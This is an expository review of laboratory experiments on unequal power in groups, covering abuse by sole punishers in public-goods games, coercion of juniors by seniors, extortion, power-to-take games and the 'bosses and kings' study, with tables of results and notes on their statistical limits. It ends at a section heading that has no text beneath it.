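In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) put 384 people in Bonn into groups of four for a 30-round public-goods game. Each member had 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot paid 0.5 to each member. The computer picked one member at random to be the punisher for all 30 rounds. Fining cost the punisher nothing. The punisher received new fine points each round. Each point took one token from another member, and leftover points were worthless.

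If all four members give everything, each earns 40. An ordinary member who gives nothing while the others give everything earns 50, so a fine of 10 cancels the gain. The punisher can earn the same 50 without risking a fine. The other three then earn 30 each, which is still more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. A selfish punisher therefore has good reason to give nothing and make the others contribute.

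Hoeft and Mill define abuse of power as fining someone who contributed more than the punisher did. They measure it by taking the highest contribution among the players whom the punisher fined in a round and subtracting the punisher's own. A punisher who contributes 5 tokens and fines only someone who contributed 18 has abused power by 13 tokens.

The experiment varied the punisher's power and what the ordinary members could see. The punisher had either 30 fine points a round, just enough to cancel the gain from free-riding for all three others, or 120, enough to wipe out everyone's earnings in any situation. The ordinary members saw either only the group's total or what each person had given. Each of the four combinations had 24 groups.

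| | 30 points, total shown | 30 points, individuals shown | 120 points, total shown | 120 points, individuals shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers who ever abused power | 88% | 83% | 83% | 79% |
| Rounds with abuse, all punishers | 53% | 44% | 64% | 36% |
| Average size of abuse, in tokens | 7.2 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Punisher's contribution | 8.3 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| Others' average contribution | 15.3 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 16.9 |

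Overall, 83.3% of punishers abused their power at least once in 30 rounds. A punisher who gave 15 tokens and fined someone who gave 16 just once would count, but the abuse was mostly neither rare nor slight, as the second and third rows show. Punishers gave 9.38 tokens on average, and the others gave 16.19. At those averages, a punisher earned about 39.6 a round, almost as much as under full cooperation, while the others earned about 32.8 before fines.

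Few punishers gave close to the average amount. The two most common choices were to give everything and to give nothing, and the share who gave everything ranged from 22% to 50% across the four conditions.

Unlike the fines in Bone and colleagues' pairs, these fines led ordinary members to give more, and larger fines led to larger increases. One likely reason is that the punishers were predictable. Once a punisher had fined a certain contribution, anyone who gave that amount again had a 90% chance of another fine. Members also could not sit out or retaliate. The punisher's own contribution had little influence on what the others gave, so few punishers can have led by example.

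A punisher who matches what the others gave last round, and fines them to push them toward full contribution, would count as abusive for the first few rounds, though that word may be too harsh. Hoeft and Mill checked for this by comparing the fined contribution with what the punisher gave in the following round, and the results did not change. In a follow-up study by Hoeft, Mill and a co-author, punishers, ordinary members and outsiders all rated it as inappropriate for the punisher to give less than the others. Many of the punishers in Bonn were therefore probably breaking a rule they themselves accepted, rather than taking what they saw as fair pay for policing the group.

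Every group in this experiment had a punisher, so the experiment cannot show how much the punishers raised contributions. The ordinary members earned well above the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed, unless fines took most of that gain.

### What changed when the others could see

Among punishers with 120 points, the average abuse fell from 8.5 tokens to 4.0 when ordinary members could see what the punisher gave. It fell even though those members could respond only by giving less themselves, which would also have hurt each other and risked a fine. The punishers may have felt shame or guilt, or cared about their image, but the experiment wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart.

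Among punishers with 30 points, the drop from 7.2 to 5.8 could easily be due to chance. Hoeft and Mill had expected the opposite, that the most powerful would care least about what others saw. They suggest that people with overwhelming power may come to see it as a responsibility, while people with limited power worry about losing it.

This explanation may not be needed, because chance could easily produce the difference it accounts for. Visibility lowered abuse by 4.5 tokens at one level of power and 1.5 at the other, and the published means and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.4 for that 3-token difference. Averaged over both levels of power, visibility lowered abuse by about 3 tokens with a standard error of 1.2, which is harder to attribute to chance.

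The conditions differ more clearly in how abuse changed over time. Abuse grew over the 30 rounds in every condition except the one with 120 points and visible contributions, and when contributions were hidden, it grew faster with 120 points than with 30. Hoeft and Mill's claim that more power leads to more abuse rests on this growth, since the average amounts (8.5 against 7.2) are close. However, their statistical model lets groups differ in how much abuse they had but not in how quickly it grew, which probably makes the trends look more certain than they are. There is better evidence that visibility restrains sole punishers than that extra power makes them more abusive.

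### Punishers with less to gain

Punishers can easily exploit the others when they can fine for free and withhold their own contributions. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) removed both conditions in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*. They put 240 students in Bonn into groups of five for 30 rounds. Four members could contribute to a pot. The fifth, the authority, could not contribute but got 0.4 from every token in the pot. In half of the groups only the authority could fine, and in the rest the four contributors could fine each other. In both cases, a punisher paid 1 to take away 3.

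This authority earned more only if the others gave more, so its interests were close to the group's. When everyone saw contributions accurately, groups with an authority gave about as much as groups that policed themselves. The experiment could have missed a moderate difference, because each condition had only eight groups and most contributions in both were close to the maximum of 20. Contributors in the self-policing groups often fined people who had cooperated, while authorities did not.

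Fischer and colleagues also tested the effect of false signals about contributions. When a quarter of the signals were false, the self-policing groups fined each other more in the first half of the game, but gave more in the second half than the groups with an authority. Earnings did not clearly differ. When half of the signals were false, contributions were lower still under both arrangements.

Earlier experiments comparing groups with a sole punisher to groups in which everyone could punish gave mixed results. In two cited by Fischer and colleagues, groups gave less under a randomly chosen sole punisher. In another, where the role passed to someone new each round and fining was expensive, groups with a sole punisher gave as much as the others and wasted less on fines. Fischer and colleagues think that groups with one punisher vary more because their success depends on that person's ability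 and willingness to pay for fines. Groups with one strong member and three weak ones may have avoided this problem because the weak members could still fine others.

A sole punisher can destroy other people's money but can't take it. In *The Dictatorial Public Goods Game*, Camera, Charness and colleagues (2025) let one member, the administrator, decide after everyone had contributed whether to invest the pot for the group or keep it. These groups were less efficient than groups playing an ordinary public-goods game with nobody in charge. The administrators' choices also depended on whether the experimenters described the decision as providing a public good or as seizing a resource.

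### Power that the group hands over

In all of these experiments, the experimenter decided who held the power. An experiment at Maastricht University let group members decide who held it. The 350 students played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. Each member had 20 units a round, and every unit put in the pot paid 0.3 units to each member. Members could then pay to fine each other, and the size of the fine depended on the punisher's power.

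Everyone began with a power of 1, which meant they could pay 1 to take 1 away from another member. Before each round, members could choose again whether to give some or all of their own power to others, at no cost. A member who received one other person's full power could pay 1 to take away 2. The giver could still pay for fines, but those fines had no effect. The group's total power stayed the same, and everyone saw who held how much power, who had contributed what and who had fined whom.

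The experimenters compared three kinds of group. In 16 groups, everyone kept a power of 1. In 27 groups, members could transfer power as they liked. In another 27, each member's power changed exactly as it had for a counterpart in one of the groups that could transfer power. These copied groups had the same inequality, but their members had not chosen who held the power.

Members of all three kinds of group initially contributed about half of what they had. In the fitted trends, contributions then fell by 0.28 units a round in the equal groups and by 0.06 in the copied groups, but rose by 0.18 in the voluntary groups. The experimenters could not distinguish the trend in the copied groups from that in the equal groups. Earnings also grew faster in the voluntary groups than in the other two. Contributions in the copied groups did not collapse, but inequality that members had not chosen brought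 little or none of the benefit seen in the voluntary groups.

Members tended to give power to people who had contributed at least the average in the first round and had fined free-riders in the second. These people did so before anyone knew that power would be transferable, so they can't have been trying to win it. Most of the power came from members who rarely fined anyone. Those who received it spent more on fining, and the most powerful members tended to earn less than the rest of their group, whereas in Bonn the punishers earned more.

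Contributions rose when the power to punish became more concentrated, even after the experimenters accounted for the fines people had received. The threat of a strong punisher seems to have made free-riders contribute more, separately from the effect of the fines, as Bone and colleagues suspected in their experiment with pairs.

Cooperation rose in 17 of the voluntary groups and fell in the other 10. The two sets of groups had started at similar levels of cooperation, and for most of the game their members gave away similar amounts of power. In the groups where cooperation rose, members gave more of that power to the member who had most reliably fined free-riders. In the others, they spread it among different members or passed it around in circles.

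The power to punish may work differently when group members grant it. They can choose someone who has already paid to punish cheats. They can also take the power back, so a punisher who stops contributing or starts fining cooperators may have less power in the next round. People may also resent a fine less from someone the group has backed. Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups cooperated more under an elected punisher than under a random one, although both punished in much the same way.

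The Maastricht experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the voluntary groups could both choose their punishers and drop them. Electing a punisher once may not be enough to make them contribute as much as everyone else. Castillo and Hamman (2020), in *Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions*, compared elected punishers with appointed ones, and according to Hoeft and Mill, elected punishers also contributed less than the other members.

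Bonn and Maastricht also differed in the cost of fining. Punishers in Maastricht paid for every fine, so the position didn't appeal to anyone who wanted to profit from it. The other members also usually kept some power, and could fine a punisher who cheated. A permanent punisher who could fine for free might behave badly even if the group had chosen them, and one picked at random who had to pay might fine too little.

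People hand over this power only under some conditions. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players move between groups with different rules. The popularity of central punishment depended on how well players could observe each other's contributions and on whether cooperators were safe from fines.

### Demands backed by fines

In a public-goods game, even a selfish punisher can leave the others better off, because contributions increase the total money. But when two players divide a fixed sum, whatever one gains the other loses. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2012), in *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation*, gave one player power over such a sum in an experiment with 40 pairs of students in Melbourne.

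One player in each pair was the senior and the other the junior, and they played ten rounds together. In each round the senior asked for a level of effort between 0 and 10. The junior then chose any level, and the senior could respond with a fine. With e for the junior's effort and p for the fine, the earnings were

senior: 12 + 2e − 0.2p

junior: 24 − 2e − p.

The senior thus paid 1 to take away 5, and could reduce the junior's earnings to zero but not below. Without fines, their earnings always totaled 36. At e = 3, each got 18 (12 + 6 and 24 − 6). Nikiforakis and his co-authors treated this as the fair level and called anything above it exploitation.

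Suppose the senior asks for an effort of 6. If the junior obeys, the senior earns 24 and the junior 12. If the junior gives only 3 and the senior imposes a fine of 7, the junior earns 24 − 6 − 7 = 11, less than by obeying. The fine costs the senior 1.4, leaving 12 + 6 − 1.4 = 16.6. But if the junior then obeys in the next round, the senior earns 6 more than from an effort of 3, about four times what the fine cost. With ten rounds to play, a senior could reasonably hope to gain from a few early fines.

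Theory does not predict that this will work. By backward induction, a selfish senior would never pay for a fine, so a selfish junior would make no effort, leaving the senior with 12 and the junior with 24. Some seniors may dislike earning less than the junior, and a fine that costs them 1 narrows the gap by 4. These seniors would fine juniors who gave less than 3, and juniors who expected this would give exactly 3. Under both theories, the senior gets no more than an equal split, and the senior's demand has no effect.

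The experimenters also varied what juniors knew. In half the pairs, both players knew how effort affected both players' earnings. In the other half, the senior knew this, but the junior knew only that more effort earned the senior more.

| Average per round | Junior knew the senior's earnings | Junior did not |
|---|---|---|
| Effort demanded | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| Effort given | 3.03 | 3.64 |
| Fine | 2.49 | 4.10 |
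| Senior's earnings after fines and fees | about 17.6 | about 18.5 |
| Junior's earnings after fines | 15.5 | 12.4 |

Seniors asked for more than a fair share even when the junior knew their earnings, but they asked for much more when the junior did not and so could not tell that the demand was unfair. Their most common demand was 3 in the first case and 6 in the second. The difference appeared in the first round, before any senior had seen how the junior would respond.

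Juniors disobeyed in both cases. Informed juniors gave 1.63 less than the senior asked for, and uninformed juniors gave 2.72 less. The informed juniors gave almost exactly the fair amount, so seniors failed to exploit them. The uninformed juniors gave slightly more than the fair amount. They seem to have suspected that seniors would take advantage of their ignorance, although they could not know by how much. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2014) drew the same main conclusions in the journal version of the paper.

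The small amount of exploitation that succeeded took far more from juniors than it gave seniors. When juniors were uninformed, seniors ended up with about half a unit more than an equal split would have given them, and juniors with 5.6 units less. Most of that loss went to fines, which nobody received. When juniors were informed, seniors earned slightly less than 18, so those who tried to get more than an equal split would on average have done better to accept one. The power to punish may still have been worth a lot to seniors, because juniors might have made much less effort without it. No pairs played without fines, so the experiment does not show how much less.

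Most seniors paid to fine their juniors. Fifteen of the 20 seniors with informed juniors fined at least once, as did 18 of the 20 with uninformed juniors. Juniors who fell further short of the demand received larger fines, even when they made the same effort. So seniors punished disobedience as well as low effort, contrary to both theories.

The fines made no difference to informed juniors' effort in the next round, and uninformed juniors put in slightly less effort after a larger fine. Demands had more influence. Juniors put in about 0.3 units more effort for each extra unit the senior asked for. The comparison for fines has the same weakness as the one in Bone and colleagues' pairs, because seniors mostly fined the juniors who resisted most.

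The seniors' sense of fairness may explain why they asked for less when juniors were informed. At the end of the session, after the players had swapped roles for ten rounds, each player rated how acceptable various demands were, from 1 (very acceptable) to 4 (very unacceptable). They earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, so the ratings measured what people thought others would approve of. Players who had started as seniors rated a demand for 5 at 2.30 if their own junior had been informed and at 1.45 if not. Some of them may have been justifying what they had just done, but players from the uninformed pairs, whatever their role, also rated a demand for 5 as less acceptable when the junior knew the senior's earnings (2.05) than when the junior did not (1.53).

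Visibility thus restrained seniors in Melbourne much as it did some punishers in Bonn. But the informed juniors could also respond to what they saw by refusing to work harder and accepting the fine.

### What made people obey

In a later version of the game, seniors found a better way than fining to get effort. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2015), in *Managerial bonuses, subordinates’ disobedience, and coercion*, called the two players managers and subordinates and kept the same payoffs, with both players fully informed. In some sessions, ten managers competed for two large bonuses, awarded for the highest total earnings. The larger bonus was worth five times what a manager would earn from ten rounds of fair effort.

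When managers had to keep the bonus for themselves, subordinates became less willing to obey. Managers were nearly twice as likely to fine disobedience as in sessions without a bonus, although the fines did not pay off, and subordinates earned less. In other sessions, managers could share the bonus with their subordinate after the last round but could not promise to. These managers made far greater demands, and most subordinates responded with maximum effort, at the risk that a selfish manager would keep the whole bonus. Managers usually gave a substantial part of it to subordinates who had worked hard, and earned no less than managers who could not share. They fined subordinates no more often than managers in sessions without a bonus.

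The power to fine was the same in all of these sessions. What changed was whether the subordinate could expect to benefit from obeying.

### A harsher threat

Perhaps coercion failed in Melbourne because the fines were too mild. In *Extortion in the laboratory* (Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter, 2011), one player demanded a payment from the other in each of 15 rounds and could punish a refusal. For a fixed fee of a quarter of their endowment, the demander could destroy as much of the other player's earnings as they liked. At the extreme, they could pay 1 to take away 16, compared with 5 in Melbourne.

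Most players paid, and hardly anyone refused every demand, so the threat clearly worked. By the same reasoning as in Melbourne, selfish players would neither have paid nor punished. But demanders punished more often and more severely as they gained experience. Bolle and colleagues think the behavior fits players who take some satisfaction in the other's loss.

Nikiforakis and colleagues read this apparent success as little evidence that coercion works when both sides have full information. Their reading is reasonable, because most of the demands would only have equalized the two players' earnings. The fee was a quarter of the demander's endowment, so a player who could lose 16 times the fee had four times that endowment at stake. Someone with that much more might see a demand for an equal split as fair and pay it with little resentment. But demanders asked for more as the game went on, and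 the other players became more likely to accept, so the threat may have achieved more than an appeal to fairness would have.

Punishment achieved much less than the threat of it. Every type of victim that Bolle and colleagues identified either ignored a fine or became less cooperative after one. In another laboratory game about extortion, however, fines were rare but effective. The demands in that game were modest and in proportion to what the victim had earned.

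## How do the weak respond when the strong can take what they have?

An extortionist needs the victim to hand over the money, so a victim willing to suffer the consequences can refuse. Some strong players can take the money without the victim's agreement, as when a government deducts tax from wages or a landlord keeps a deposit. When experimenters give one player this power, that player usually claims around 60% of what the other has. Most weak players accept the loss, but some destroy their own money so that the strong player can't have it. Groups build up less shared wealth when their members know that a strong player can take it.

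### The power-to-take game

Bosman and van Winden (2002), in *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment*, introduced a simple game for studying this. Two players each have some money, and the experimenters randomly make one of them the taker and the other the responder. The taker first chooses a take rate, t, which is the share of the responder's money that the taker will claim. The responder sees this number and then chooses d, the share of their own money to destroy. The taker gets t of whatever remains. If both players start with Y, they end with

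taker: Y + t(1 − d)Y

responder: (1 − t)(1 − d)Y.

Suppose each player has 15 guilders and the taker chooses a rate of 60%. If the responder destroys nothing, the taker ends with 24 guilders and the responder with 6. If the responder destroys half, only 7.50 is left to divide, so the taker ends with 19.50 and the responder with 3. The responder can't destroy any of the taker's own 15 guilders, so the taker never ends with less than that.

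A selfish responder would never destroy anything at a take rate below 100%, because keeping even 1% is better than keeping nothing. At 100%, the responder is indifferent because they end up with nothing either way. A selfish taker who foresees this will claim 99% or everything.

Bosman and van Winden compare the game to taxation, monopoly pricing and employment. A worker who resents the terms of a job can't take money from the employer but can put in less effort, which leaves both worse off.

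### What it costs to resist

When the responder destroys a unit, the taker loses the share t that they would have taken, and the responder loses the remaining 1 − t. The taker therefore loses t/(1 − t) for each unit the responder loses.

| Take rate | Responder's loss per unit destroyed | Taker's loss per unit destroyed | Harm to the taker per unit sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
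| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

In the punishment games, the experimenter fixed the fee-to-fine ratio. Here the taker sets it by choosing the take rate, and a higher rate makes punishment cheaper for the responder. At a take rate of 80%, the responder can pay 1 unit to cost the taker 4, the same ratio Bone and colleagues gave their strong players.

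Even so, the responder can't catch up with the taker by destroying money. If both start with Y, the taker finishes ahead by Y + (2t − 1)(1 − d)Y, where t is the take rate and d is the share of the responder's money destroyed. At a take rate of 70% and 15 guilders each, that gap is 21 guilders if the responder destroys nothing and 15 if the responder destroys everything. Destruction narrows the gap at take rates above 50% and widens it below 50%, so a responder who dislikes being behind has a reason to destroy only when the taker claims more than half.

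### How much takers claimed, and who fought back

The working-paper version of the study, *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (Bosman and van Winden, 2000), lists the decisions of all 39 pairs of students, who played in Amsterdam. The students first earned money from a half-hour computer task, and most earned the maximum of 15 guilders, about $7.50. They then played the game once, anonymously, passing their decisions in envelopes so that even the experimenters couldn't see who had made which decision.

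The average take rate was 58.5%, and the most common choice was 70%. Only three takers claimed nothing. Eight of the 39 responders (21%) destroyed money, and seven of those eight destroyed all or almost all of their money.

The table groups the pairs by take rate. Its last column gives the average share of the responder's original money that the takers ended up with.

| Take rate | Pairs | Responders who destroyed money | Share the takers got |
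|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 13 | 0 | 30% |
| 60–67% | 7 | 0 | 65% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 55% |
| 75–100% | 8 | 5 | 31% |

Takers who claimed 75% or more earned no more on average than those who claimed half or less. Takers earned the most when they claimed just less than the share at which responders began to destroy the money. Some rows contain only seven or eight pairs, so one different decision would change their averages noticeably, but the pattern fits what the takers said. Most said they were trying to earn as much as possible and held back because they feared the responder would destroy the money.

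The threat of destruction thus gave responders some protection, including the majority who never carried it out, but it protected only about a third of their money. No responder destroyed anything at a take rate of 67% or lower, so a taker could claim that much with little apparent risk.

Fehr and Schmidt's well-known theory of fairness assumes that people dislike inequality, especially when they are behind. Bosman and van Winden found that it predicts responders' behavior fairly well. Under the theory, responders should destroy nothing when the taker claims less than 50%, and usually destroy either nothing or everything when the taker claims more. The theory does much worse with the takers. It predicts that 40% will claim nothing and that none will claim more than two-thirds, but 8% claimed nothing and almost half claimed 70% or more.

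### Irritation, contempt and surprise

Bosman and van Winden also asked responders to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they had felt each of eleven emotions on learning the take rate. Responders who destroyed money reported much more irritation than those who did not (5.9 against 3.6) and much more contempt (5.3 against 2.4). None of the other emotions clearly predicted destruction, including envy, which higher take rates increased. This suggests that responders were objecting to what the taker had done to them, and not just to having less money.

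The responders answered these questions after making their decisions, so those who had destroyed their own earnings may have exaggerated their irritation to justify it. However, *Reciprocity and Emotions when Reciprocators know each other* (Reuben and van Winden, 2004) cites an experiment that measured skin conductance, a sign of physical arousal. Arousal was also associated with destruction, and it matched the feelings people reported, so the responders are unlikely to have simply made up their emotions afterwards.

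Responders were also more likely to destroy at a given take rate if they had expected a lower one. Of the 22 who said what rate they had expected, only those who faced a higher one destroyed anything. In the fitted model, destruction became more likely than not when the actual rate was more than 20 percentage points above the expected rate. If this holds more generally, people who are used to losing most of what they have may resist less, even when resisting costs them no more than it costs others.

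Destruction increases with the take rate both because responders get angrier and because punishment gets cheaper. *Giving and Costless Retaliation in the Power-to-Take Game* (Drouvelis, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2015 study by Galeotti attributed about 70% of the punishment in earlier power-to-take experiments to the form of punishment the game allows. The two explanations are compatible, since an irritated responder still has to decide whether punishing is worth the money. Several responders in Amsterdam said they had been tempted to punish but needed the cash.

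### Earned money and given money

In *The impact of real effort and emotions in the power-to-take game*, Bosman, Sutter and van Winden (2005) found that responders destroyed money more often, and destroyed more of it in total, when the experimenters had given it to them than when they had earned it. Responders who had been given money also often destroyed only part of it, whereas those who had earned it tended to destroy all or nothing. Takers behaved much the same in both cases.

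This may be partly because responders expected substantially lower take rates when the money was a gift, so the same take rate was a worse surprise. They may also have found it easier to destroy money they hadn't worked for. Either way, experiments that hand out money, as most do, may exaggerate how much people would sacrifice to punish someone who takes their wages.

### Two responders who know each other

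A strong player often takes from several people at once. Reuben and van Winden studied this with 177 students in Amsterdam, in groups of one taker and two responders. Each player had 10 euros, and the taker had to set the same take rate for both responders. The responders then decided at the same time how much to destroy, and neither could affect the other's earnings.

In some groups, the responders were strangers. In the others, they had signed up for the experiment together, and most described themselves as friends. The takers knew which kind of pair they faced.

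| | Strangers | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Average take rate | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| Responders who destroyed something | 31% | 40% |
| Share of all responders' money destroyed | 18% | 29% |
| Responders who destroyed something, at take rates of 60% or more | 43% | 67% |
| Share of money destroyed, at take rates of 60% or more | 26% | 54% |

Friends resisted high take rates much more than strangers did, although about a third of responders in both kinds of pair reported strong anger. The angry friends were more likely to destroy some of their money (71% did, compared with 44% of the angry strangers), and they destroyed a larger share of it (69%, compared with 29%).

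Reuben and van Winden think the responders' feelings toward each other explain this. Strangers who had destroyed more than the other responder felt angrier and more disappointed than those who had destroyed less. Among friends, the one who had destroyed more did not feel worse. Friends who had destroyed less than their partner felt worse than those who had destroyed the same amount, so they had a reason to destroy as much as their partner. In some pairs of friends, both destroyed almost everything, which never happened with strangers. Friends could have shared their earnings afterwards, but those who planned to do so were no better at coordinating than those who did not.

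Takers were about equally likely to choose a high rate whether the people they took from were friends or strangers to each other. With strangers, takers who claimed 60% or more earned 3.13 euros more on average than those who claimed less, but with friends they earned 2.01 euros less. A taker who played repeatedly might learn to be more careful with people who know each other, or to keep them apart.

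The comparison suggests that a weak player's power depends partly on the other weak players. Friends were more willing than strangers to do damage, although each person could do the same amount. The comparison is not perfect, because people who sign up for an experiment with a friend may differ from those who come alone.

Responders' expectations again predicted destruction, and this time the experimenters recorded them before responders saw the take rate. The gap between the actual and expected rates predicted destruction better than the gap between the actual rate and the one responders considered fair. Unlike in the first experiment, surprise also made the emotions stronger.

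### When the stakes are higher

People who readily destroy a few dollars to make a point might be more careful with larger sums. Bosman, Hennig-Schmidt and Van Winden (2017), in *Emotion at Stake*, tested this with 144 students in Chengdu, China. Half played with 30 yuan each, about 4 euros at the time, and half with 300 yuan. The larger sum was nearly half the city's average monthly income. The experimenters also compared the low-stakes game with earlier sessions in Amsterdam and Innsbruck, where each player had about 7 euros.

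| | China, low stakes | China, high stakes | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average take rate | 59% | 69% | 60% |
| Average share destroyed | 28% | 22% | 25% |

The low-stakes results in China and Europe were almost the same. Higher stakes made no statistically clear difference to how much takers claimed or how much responders destroyed. However, each Chinese version had only 36 pairs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the ten-point rise in the take rate may be real.

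The size of the stakes did seem to affect when responders fought back. Responders with 300 yuan were less likely to destroy money than those with 30 yuan when the take rate was below about 80%, and more likely when it was above. Destruction was related to anger, irritation and fear with 30 yuan, and to contempt with 300. Bosman and colleagues suggest that people with more to lose cool their anger into contempt, which restrains them until the other player takes too much. The 80% figure is uncertain because it comes from curves fitted to a small number of decisions. It is clearer that high stakes did not stop responders from punishing, since 14 of the 36 with 300 yuan destroyed money that would have been worth a lot to them.

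In China, unlike in the earlier experiments, responders' expectations made no clear difference to whether they destroyed anything.

### When the weak can hit the taker directly

Responders in the basic game can hurt the taker only by giving up money themselves. Drouvelis and colleagues tested what happens when responders can punish for free. In Osaka, 162 students each earned 1,000 yen, about $9, and played the game once. In some versions, the responder could destroy part of the taker's 1,000 yen at no cost, instead of destroying their own money. In some versions, the taker could give money to the responder instead of taking it. In the table, gifts count as negative take rates.

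| | Basic game | Taker could give | Responder could punish for free | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average take rate | 56% | 58% | 57% | 30% |
| Responders who destroyed their own money | 3 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 19 |
| Responders who destroyed the taker's money | – | – | 14 of 20 | 9 of 19 |
| Taker's earnings, in yen | 1,460 | 1,403 | 949 | 970 |
| Responder's earnings, in yen | 443 | 390 | 429 | 702 |

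Responders often used the free punishment. When the taker could not give, those who punished destroyed 82% of the taker's money on average. Takers in that version ended with less than the 1,000 yen they started with. Even so, they claimed as much as in the basic game, and responders earned no more. Free punishment by itself reduced the pair's combined earnings from 1,902 to 1,377 yen.

Drouvelis and colleagues were surprised that the threat didn't make takers more careful. One possible reason is that the threat makes it risky to claim a moderate share, while claiming everything remains safe. A taker who claims 60% and then loses all of their own money ends with 600 yen. A taker who claims everything ends with at least 1,000, because the responder can destroy either the taker's money or the responder's own, but not both. Takers did choose 0% and 100% more often when responders could punish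 for free, although the difference from the basic game could be due to chance.

This reasoning doesn't explain why takers claimed so much less when they could also give. The option to give did not make taking less profitable, and when gifts were possible but free punishment was not, nobody gave anything. Drouvelis and colleagues think taking looks worse when the taker could have been generous, so takers expected harsher punishment. In the versions without free punishment, responders destroyed more of their own money when the taker could have given, which fits this explanation. But each version had only about 20 pairs, and the result depends on combining two changes, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

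### What a single round leaves out

All of these power-to-take experiments lasted one round, so a responder who destroyed money gained nothing from it except perhaps satisfaction. In a longer relationship, destroying money could earn the responder more later. Suppose a taker claims 70% and the responder destroys everything, giving up 0.3Y. If the taker then claims only 50% in later rounds, the responder gains 0.2Y each time and recovers the loss within two rounds. But the taker could also keep claiming 70% until the responder stops resisting. One-round games can't show which of them would give in.

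Responders also couldn't leave, hide their money or produce less. In the original experiment, they earned their money before they heard about the taking game, so the threat of losing it couldn't discourage them from working. Outside the laboratory, the power to take may do the most harm by discouraging work. For example, people who expect to lose their harvest may plant less.

### Bosses and kings

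In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) studied groups in which people had to decide whether to create shared wealth, knowing that someone else might take it. The experiment involved 70 groups of four students at two American universities, and each group played once.

In the public-goods game, each player had $10. Every dollar put in the pot became $3, which the group shared equally. A player who contributed x therefore earned

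10 − x + 3/4 × (total contributed).

In the common-pool game, the group started with $120 in the pot. Each player could withdraw up to $30, but received only $1 for every $3 withdrawn. The group shared the rest equally, so a player who withdrew z earned

z/3 + 1/4 × (120 − total withdrawn).

The two games have the same payoffs. Contributing $1 in the first has the same effect as leaving $3 in the second. In either game, each player earns $30 if everyone cooperates fully and $10 if nobody cooperates. A selfish player would contribute nothing in the first and withdraw the full $30 in the second.

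Cox and colleagues ran three versions of each game. In the equal version, all four players chose at the same time. In the boss version, three players chose first, and the fourth saw their choices and then chose under the same limits. In the king version, the fourth player also moved last but could take everything the others had put in the pot or left there. Like any player who made a withdrawal, the king received $1 for every $3 taken.

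The first two rows of the table come from the experiment, and the other rows are calculated from them using the formulas. A positive number in the second row means the last player added to the pot. In the common-pool game, that number is measured from the point where the king has already withdrawn the $30 allowed to an ordinary player.

| Averages | Boss, public-goods game | King, public-goods game | King, common-pool game |
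|---|---|---|---|
| Each first mover put in or left | $16.44 | $15.84 | $13.41 |
| Last player added or took | +$10.62 | −$0.63 | −$18.16 |
| Final pot | about $60 | about $47 | about $22 |
| Group's total earnings | about $80 | about $71 | about $55 |
| Last player's earnings | about $21.50 | about $21.90 | about $21.60 |
| Each first mover's earnings | about $19.50 | about $16.40 | about $11.00 |

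A group could earn between $40 and $120. Groups with a king in the common-pool game achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain from cooperating. In both games, groups with a king earned clearly less than groups of equals. A boss had a smaller effect. In the public-goods game, groups with a boss contributed less than equals did, though the difference could just about be due to chance. In the common-pool game, a boss made no detectable difference.

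Some of the damage came from the first movers, who cooperated less when they faced a king than when all four players were equal. They still put in about half of what they could in the public-goods game, and left somewhat less than half of what they could in the common-pool game, although a selfish king would have taken all of it.

The kings gained little from their extra power. The last player earned between $21 and $22 in all three columns, while the first movers' earnings fell from $19.50 to $11. This is because taking from the pot destroyed most of the money taken. A king who took $3 received $1 but lost 75 cents as a member of the group, and so gained only 25 cents overall, while the other three players lost 75 cents each. The damage might be smaller if kings could take money without destroying most of its value, but they would then have more reason to take it.

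### Why kings took more from a common pool

Kings took almost nothing on balance in the public-goods game and a great deal in the common-pool game, although both games gave them the same monetary choices. Kings accounted for about 70% of the difference between the final pots. First movers accounted for the rest, although their behavior did not differ clearly between the games.

Cox and colleagues explain this with a theory of reciprocity, in which people respond to how generous others have been. Theories in which people care only about how much each person ends up with can't explain it, whether those people are selfish or dislike inequality. In the public-goods game, the pot starts empty, so every dollar in it is a favor from the first movers. In the common-pool game, the pot starts full, so the first movers can only reduce it. If the three first movers contribute $14 between them in the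 public-goods game, they add $42 to the pot, which the king may see as generous. The equivalent in the common-pool game is to withdraw $48 of the $90 they are allowed, which the king may see as greedy.

The theory also implies that a king should be kinder when the first movers have cooperated more, but the experiment gives little support for that. Once Cox and colleagues accounted for the type of game, the first movers' cooperation did not clearly predict what the last player did. Another explanation is that kings felt less entitled to take money that had belonged to someone else. In the common-pool game, the money had never belonged to any individual, so a king may not have felt that they were taking it from anyone.

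The difference between the kings also deserves some caution because the experimenters noticed it partway through collecting the data. They then doubled the number of groups with a king to check that it wasn't an accident of a small sample. The extra groups help, but tests that include the groups where experimenters first saw a pattern tend to make it look stronger than it is. Groups with a king reached lower totals in the common-pool game than in the public-goods game, but the evidence for that gap was only moderately strong even with the extra groups.

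Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2012) reached the same conclusion in a later version of the comparison, *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, published in the *Southern Economic Journal* in 2013. Players with equal power did about as well in either game, but unequal power led to significantly lower efficiency in the common-pool game. The paper compares the same kinds of games as the earlier version and may draw on many of the same groups, so it should probably not count as independent confirmation.

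### Kings who play more than once

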